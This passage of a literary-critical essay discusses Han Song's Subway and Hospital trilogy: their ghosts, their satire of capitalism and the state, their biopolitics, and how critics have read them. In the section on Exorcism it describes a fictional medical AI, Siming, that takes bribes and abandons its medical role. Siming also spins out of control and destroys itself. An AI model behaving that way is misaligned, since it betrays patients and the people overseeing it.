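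Between the two versions, Han and another Xinhua reporter investigated a slope in Yunnan where villagers heard a dead army marching at night. In their 2001 book, they favoured the explanation that minerals in the rock had recorded old sounds and were playing them back. Afterwards Han immersed himself in ghost stories, above all Pu Songling's *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*, written around 1700. The ghosts in *Subway* very likely came from this research, though Han had already written about graves in "Tombs of the Universe".

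In the old tales, a shape-changing creature crosses a boundary and lives on, like a silkworm that seems to die and emerges as a moth. It often passes for an ordinary person. Huang contrasts this with the Western monster, which frightens people directly. Kaka fits the Chinese pattern well. Xiao Wu compares her to Pu's tender ghost women, who warm young scholars' beds at night and turn into skeletons at dawn.

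Huang also acknowledges Han's other sources. Han quotes Ezra Pound's poem "In a Station of the Metro", where faces in a crowd become petals, and a story by the Japanese writer Kajio Shinji about non-humans who live unnoticed among their neighbours. The cover of *Subway* advertised the book as both a *Strange Tales* for the age of technology and a Kafka in an electronic cage. Han has said that before writing the book, in which commuters turn into insects, he had read only one work by Kafka, "The Metamorphosis".

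The case for capitalism as a theme rests on details that are hard to explain otherwise. In "Last Train", corpse-blue Coca-Cola advertisements light up the city, and the porters bottle people like a soft drink. "Symbols" has a "C drink", whose C stands for "control, contain, calculate, circle". Huang adds "capitalism", the word nobody mentions. One of the explorers reveals that he is Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers' movements to make them more efficient, and boasts of having standardized time and space. The tunnels pass through stations with the colonial-era names of Shanghai streets. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction similarly interprets *Subway* as a dystopia in which the Chinese struggle pointlessly to copy the energy of Western capitalism.

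The idea that the mutations themselves resist anything is less convincing. The butterfly people carry bar codes and work in a mine, so they look more like the system's finished product. If there is resistance, it lies in Han's writing, which mixes ghosts and old-fashioned ornate prose into a story about efficient transport.

Song argues that mainstream realism and official language leave part of Chinese life invisible, and that science fiction can show it by treating a metaphor as a fact. Han's "My Country Does Not Dream" turns people who never chose to exhaust themselves for national growth into people who literally work in their sleep. Han wrote the story about ten years before the government began to promote the "Chinese Dream", and Song reads the sleepwalkers as acting out the nightmare underneath that slogan.

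This explains the story better than resistance to the West. The committee is Chinese and so is the technology, and the Westerner exposes it. Song's argument also fits Lao Wang, who discovers something monstrous in an everyday routine and can't get anyone to believe him. But it doesn't specifically explain why the liquid recalls a soft drink or why Kaka resembles a ghost, and Huang is more useful on both points.

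One of Huang's own findings supports Song. The 1997 text of "Last Train" mentions the Cultural Revolution by name. The book replaces it with "the sleepwalking era", a time when young people hammer large iron nails into the heads of bound old men. Huang takes the new phrase to mean that campaigns to control people's minds never ended. The change is also a simple example of science fiction expressing something that had become harder to say directly.

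In the last three stories of *Subway*, the plot often breaks down altogether. Song regards the confusion as subversive, but concedes that the book may defeat its own attempt to grasp reality. The critic Jia Liyuan, whom Huang quotes, calls *Subway* an obvious example of Han's faults as a storyteller, with stiff characters and too many adjectives, and suspects that Han wrote it in a hurry. Han writes before and after his shifts at Xinhua, often at four or five in the morning. He has said that the words come straight from his subconscious, so some of the riddles in *Subway* may have no answer, even for him.

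## Citizens as permanent patients: the Hospital trilogy

The Hospital trilogy has at least as many riddles as *Subway*, but all three volumes follow one man's illness. Yang Wei, whose name sounds like the Chinese word for impotence, is a forty-year-old government employee who writes songs on the side. He travels to C City to write a song for a company, drinks the free mineral water in his hotel room and gets such a bad stomach ache that he passes out for three days. Two women from the hotel take him to hospital, where he never learns what is wrong with him and which he never really leaves.

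Michael Berry's English translation of the first volume, *Hospital*, differs from the published Chinese edition. According to a review by Jay Parker, Han accidentally sent Berry an old draft, and Berry had worked on it for some time before he noticed. Han told him to continue because the published version was full of editors' changes. They then assembled a new text from several manuscripts and some passages Han wrote for it, and Han now prefers this version to all the others.

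### Nowhere to go home to

The hospital in C City looks at first like any crowded public hospital in China. Asian Review of Books' *"Hospital" by Han Song* describes long queues and patients who bribe staff with red envelopes of cash to get ahead. Some former patients are so angry about their care that they return as suicide bombers. Yang keeps repeating the same examinations in the hope of getting a bed. The hospital had his medical records before he arrived, but he can't find out what is in them. In an exchange from Publishers Weekly's *Hospital* (2022), a surgeon tells him, "Your illness is the hospital's business."

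The other patients have got used to this and urge Yang to have faith. In a review of Berry's translation, Song (2023) writes that one of the women from the hotel even gives her life to keep him in treatment. Once he has his bed, he discovers he is living in the Age of Medicine, in which the hospital has taken over the work of family and state, and dictionaries have replaced the word "freedom" with "treatment".

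From a tower, Yang sees that every skyscraper in the city carries a huge red cross. The whole city is the hospital, and he eventually concludes that the country and the world are too. Lai explains that patients are discharged only to be transferred for more treatment or taken to the morgue. Bai Dai, a fellow patient who becomes Yang's companion, tells him that lifelong treatment is a test of faith, and that only people who truly believe in the doctors can spend their lives there safely.

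Yang is a prisoner, but part of him likes the hospital. When its newspaper announces that hundreds of millions of citizens have entered the recovery phase, he is deeply impressed, but his mind is filled with the filthy, overcrowded building, with its zombie-like patients and waterfalls of phlegm, and it enchants him.

### Six principles that no result can contradict

The Age of Medicine has six basic principles. Berry (2023), in *Michael Berry on Hospital*, gives them in English from a blog post by Han. In shorter form they are:

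1. Everyone is ill.
2. Patients are useless.
3. Illness cannot be cured.
4. Illness must be treated.
5. To be well is to be ill.
6. Great illness is no illness.

The novel's Chinese name for this system changes one character in the term for materialist dialectics, the official Marxist philosophy, so that "matter" becomes "medicine".

The principles work quite well together, though they look like nonsense. If a patient gets worse, this is expected under the third principle. If he asks to stop, the fourth forbids it, and under the second nobody needs to listen to him. If he feels better, the fifth makes his recovery a new complaint. The sixth covers even the dying, whom the hospital can also count. Lai observes that by these rules, treatments that look like failures to the reader can't fail. The doctors don't have to lie about their results, because no result could be evidence against them.

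Towards the end of the trilogy, the characters reach a machine they have long sought, which is supposed to cure every disease. It turns out to cause disease instead. In Chinese, "cure disease" and "cause disease" are both pronounced *zhìbìng*.

### Genes for loyalty

The state in *Hospital* uses big data to control the genomes of the entire population, and plans to correct every defect. One of these is a "hunger gene", which supposedly explains the cannibalism, wars and revolts in the nation's past. The next step is a standard model of how citizens behave. The state hopes to add genes for patriotism and loyalty later.

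Uncle Zhao, a university professor and model patient, tells Yang that this is the real way to save a country through medicine. He thinks the revolutionary Sun Yat-sen and Lu Xun, who gave up medicine for literature, both failed. Lai points out that Lu Xun once called science the drug for the nation's inherited disease, an idea Han takes literally, with horrible results.

Lai calls the project biopolitics, Michel Foucault's term for government that manages the births, health, lifespans and deaths of a population. The hospital's planners want to rewrite people's DNA so that disobedience would never occur to anyone, whereas Armando only read a child's DNA to find a purpose for him.

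Their plan is far from working. Patients keep rioting, running away and refusing treatment because a second brain has woken up inside them and directs what they do. Doctors treat it as a malignant tumour and cut it out. Lai reads the second brain as a form of resistance, like a virus that attacks a weak point in the system. This resistance is bleak, though, because the rebellious patient has no more control over himself than the obedient one.

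The doctors don't agree on the hospital's aim either. In a passage that Strange Horizons quotes, a Dr. Artist tells Yang that it exists to "eradicate genes" and to end the traditional meaning of life. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to add new genes, but rival factions of doctors run the hospital, and Yang cannot tell which is right.

### Robots, false memories and a suicidal AI

Yang survives an uprising in the hospital. In the second volume, *Exorcism*, he wakes up as a very old man on a hospital ship sailing a blood-red sea during the Medicinal War. The ship has almost no women or children aboard, so Lu Xun's "Save the children" has become a failed campaign to save the old by making them young again.

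The ship's doctors are nowhere to be found. According to the publisher's description in The Portobello Bookshop's listing for *Exorcism*, a procession of medical robots has taken their place, and Yang can't get any information from them. The change is smaller than it may seem, since the surgeon in C City wouldn't tell him anything either.

The same is true of Siming, the artificial intelligence in charge of medicine. Berry calls it "the Director of Destinies" in English, according to UCLA International Institute's *Making contemporary Chinese fiction accessible to Americans* (2025). Its designers installed a "red envelope program" to suit Chinese medical practice, so it expects bribes as the human staff did.

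Yang eventually meets a human doctor, a military physician called Professor Wangu, who is himself somewhere between life and death. Wangu worships Lu Xun and longs to write novels, but sees no reason to give up medicine to do so. He teaches that the essence of medicine is literature, and has invented a treatment based on this idea.

Wangu's treatment creates a tailored story for each patient to live in. It gives him new experiences and memories, raises his hopes of happiness and reduces his sense of pain. He lives in the story as a different "I", forgets what he used to look like and can't tell that the world around him is false. The six principles make it impossible to prove that a treatment has failed, and under Wangu's method the patient can't even suspect it. Drugs and the cause of the illness no longer matter, because the theory defines disease as a subjective feeling. In principle the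 treatment works on anything, and a doctor who never stopped supplying new memories could abolish death.

The hospital also depends on stories. Yang learns that it will survive as long as people believe what they hear about it, so everyone must "tell the good hospital story". Lai traces the phrase to Xi Jinping, who in 2013 called on propaganda officials to tell China's story well. The patients watch programmes by AI doctors and enter poetry competitions, and one of their poems describes the anatomy of the anal canal.

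Siming also wants to be a poet. Song's essay *重訪「新中國」未來* ("Revisiting the Future of 'New China'", 2021) describes how Siming becomes conscious, starts living for itself and turns medicine into performance art. But it can't understand the people in its care. Doctors and patients fight each other for power, and the hospital patches up the wounded, who go straight back to the war. When Siming simulates the future, the result is a mad, dying universe.

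Lai recounts the second brain's explanation for this. The universe found a flaw in its own design and turned itself into a hospital to treat itself. It created human beings in the hope that their civilization would outlive it. Human greed and cruelty only made it sicker, so it has decided to destroy humanity along with itself and start a new cycle. Siming calculates that this will happen and kills itself, although it was the least likely of anyone aboard to fall ill. The humans don't notice and go on fighting.

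In an op-ed that the UCLA International Institute quotes, Berry instead describes a "maniacal" algorithm that spins out of control, makes the chaos worse and ends up "trying to kill itself". The poet Siming identifies with gives this reading some support. Siming knows it can only be Gu Cheng, who killed his wife in 1993 before he killed himself, and not Qu Yuan, the ancient poet and statesman, or Hai Zi, whose suicide in 1989 shook a generation of young Chinese. So Siming is probably dangerous as well as desperate, but in Lai's account human behaviour drives it mad.

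### Reviving the dead

The ship sinks and Yang drowns. In the third volume, *Dead Souls*, he comes back to life in a hospital on Mars, in the Pool of Dead Souls. The Publishers Weekly review (2024) quotes a description of the pool as resembling "a massive piece of gauze soaked in blood and pus". The narration now addresses Yang as "you". The characters can't agree whether the year is 1976, when Mao died; 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic; or 2066, when *Red Star over America* is set.

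By this time all the patients are dead. A doctor explains that a hospital cannot exist without patients, so the staff have to revive them. The doctor adds that saving the dead is an even greater part of the hospital's mission than saving the living.

The revived patients rebel under a leader called Einstein and found a Medicinal Empire. They shout slogans from the Cultural Revolution, beat doctors and nurses to death and degenerate into ape-men, until the doctors strike back with real apes. The patients had promised a new hospital. They add a return to national tradition, writing ideas from an ancient classic, *The Yellow Emperor's Inner Canon*, into the official textbook, which earlier rulers had also rewritten whenever they took power. The revolt is the closest the trilogy comes to testing a change of rulers, and the new rulers never consider doing without a hospital.

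Yang then learns that he died long ago and that only his mind survives, inside the pool. *Exorcism* had explained the events of *Hospital* as his experience during Wangu's treatment. Now it seems that his mind, while in the pool, made up the events of both earlier volumes from true and false memories. Later, the pool turns out to be inside his brain. His most serious illness was amnesia, not the stomach ache.

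After people have almost wiped each other out, copies of their minds board a spaceship for "the other side of the sea", a legendary country without hospitals where everyone is healthy. The copies have human form and can live for ever, which makes death attractive. But a machine for scrapping lives sets the date of each person's death, and the only way left to defy it is to die on a different day.

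The spaceship's Chinese name is that of Mahamayuri, a Buddhist deity associated with peacocks. The prologue to *Hospital* also features a ship with this name, the *SS Mahamayuri*, which is flying to Mars in search of the Buddha. Its crew find the ruins of a hospital and birdlike creatures marked with red crosses, and the ship breaks apart. The shared name may imply that the copies are returning to the hospital they think they are leaving.

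### China, modern medicine or the universe

Song calls the hospital "a program that has no interest other than sustaining itself". He sees it as a nightmarish mirror image of China, where the national dream feeds on the people who are supposed to be dreaming it. The doctor almost states this view when arguing for reviving the dead, and a scene near the end of *Dead Souls*, quoted in Song's 2021 essay, expresses it almost as directly. The last surviving woman looks into the pool, which begins to stir. With the help of machines, the pool reconstructs or forges the hospital's history, and the hospital restores itself after every disaster.

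Siming doesn't fit so well, because a program that cared only about its own survival would not kill itself. The hospital carries on without it, so if anything in the trilogy sustains itself, it is the institution and the stories people tell about it, more than the artificial intelligence in charge.

In *Qishu*, published in The Paris Review, Berry writes that the hospital can stand for the Communist Party or the nation, that the uprisings echo the Cultural Revolution and that talk of hospital "reform" recalls Deng Xiaoping. The textbook and the good hospital story make this political reading hard to deny. Lai is more specific, reading the hospital as the state, the doctors as the Party and the patients as the people.

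Berry also reads *Hospital* through his own illness. About ten years before his 2023 essay on the novel, he had an autoimmune disorder that took more than a year to diagnose. He waited months for specialists, had painful and unnecessary surgery, and struggled with insurance paperwork. He writes that *Hospital* was the first fiction he had read that fully captured this experience. Yang's endless tests support the comparison, but the insurance company fits less well, because insurers try to limit treatment and Yang's hospital never stops it. Berry also thinks the book anticipated the pandemic, as Han himself suggested in 2022.

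Subashini Navaratnam, reviewing the novel for Strange Horizons, also warns against assuming that a Chinese dystopia must be only about the Chinese state. She quotes a passage in which the American Rockefeller Foundation opens China to foreign drug companies, which sell the country overpriced equipment and test new drugs on its people. The passage then raises doubts about whether the United States really exists and presents belief in it as another illness. The Asian Review of Books describes Chinese nationalism as a common thread in the novel. Parker wondered at times whether the racism in the anti-American passages was Han's as well as Yang's. The doubt about America's existence suggests that Han is at least partly making fun of the conspiracy theory, but it doesn't settle Parker's question.

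Lai has the most ambitious reading, in which the trilogy begins with a sick China and enlarges it into a sick universe, turning a satire on the national character into a judgement on human beings in general. The prologue supports this, since there is a hospital on Mars before Yang has drunk his mineral water. But if illness is a law of the universe, nobody in particular is to blame for the hospital, which is much the same excuse the official makes in "My Country Does Not Dream". The theory of the sick universe also comes largely from the second brain, which the reader has little reason to trust.

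Lai believes that this cosmic frame softened the satire enough for the trilogy to be published in mainland China. She contrasts the trilogy with Sheng Keyi's *The Splendid Ashes* (2018), in which the authorities treat a love of metaphor as a disease. Sheng never names China either, but only a Taiwanese press published her novel. The comparison is not quite fair. Sheng's heroine is born on 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen killings, and her father dies in them, which alone would have stopped most mainland publishers. Han's editors had also altered his text.

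Still, the frame surely helped. In its Frankfurt Rights listing for foreign buyers, which gives *Dead Souls* the English title *Phantom*, the Shanghai publisher openly calls the trilogy "anti-utopian" and says it is about life and human nature. Lai adds that mainland discussions of the books tend to avoid their sharpest political satire. These critics probably understood the satire but could write about the universe instead.

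### The reader as patient

Many readers will find the trilogy difficult. Publishers Weekly admired *Hospital* but warned that its medical terminology might overwhelm readers. Two years later it called the plot of *Dead Souls* "exhausting" and its hero, an admitted murderer and necrophiliac, too repellent to care about. Berry has sometimes wondered whether a malfunctioning AI program had written the whole thing.

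In The Paris Review, he defends the books as a dream or nightmare to experience more than to analyse. Parker found *Hospital* repetitive and at times incoherent, but argues that its style overwhelms and numbs readers until they inhabit the hospital themselves and stop registering its horrors. At one point Yang compares 3D-printed human organs to delicious dim sum.

This works better for the first volume than for the third. Yang's confusion in C City is frightening because he and the reader both still remember how a hospital ought to work. By *Dead Souls*, each new explanation cancels the one before, and it is hard to stay worried about a man who may be inventing everything, including his own death.

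The defence doesn't cover Yang's treatment of women either. He sees them, including his own daughter, as sexual objects or as aids to his inner journey. He and Bai Dai have sex in a room full of rubbish, beside the dismembered corpse of an orangutan, and he can only become aroused by imagining rape. Parker accepts that a dehumanizing hospital would produce a narrator like this, but he doubts that the misogyny was necessary and observes that in depicting dehumanization Han also dehumanizes his characters. Parker had to stop reading for a while at the scene with Bai Dai, although the corridors of excrement and the abandoned bodies had not troubled him much.
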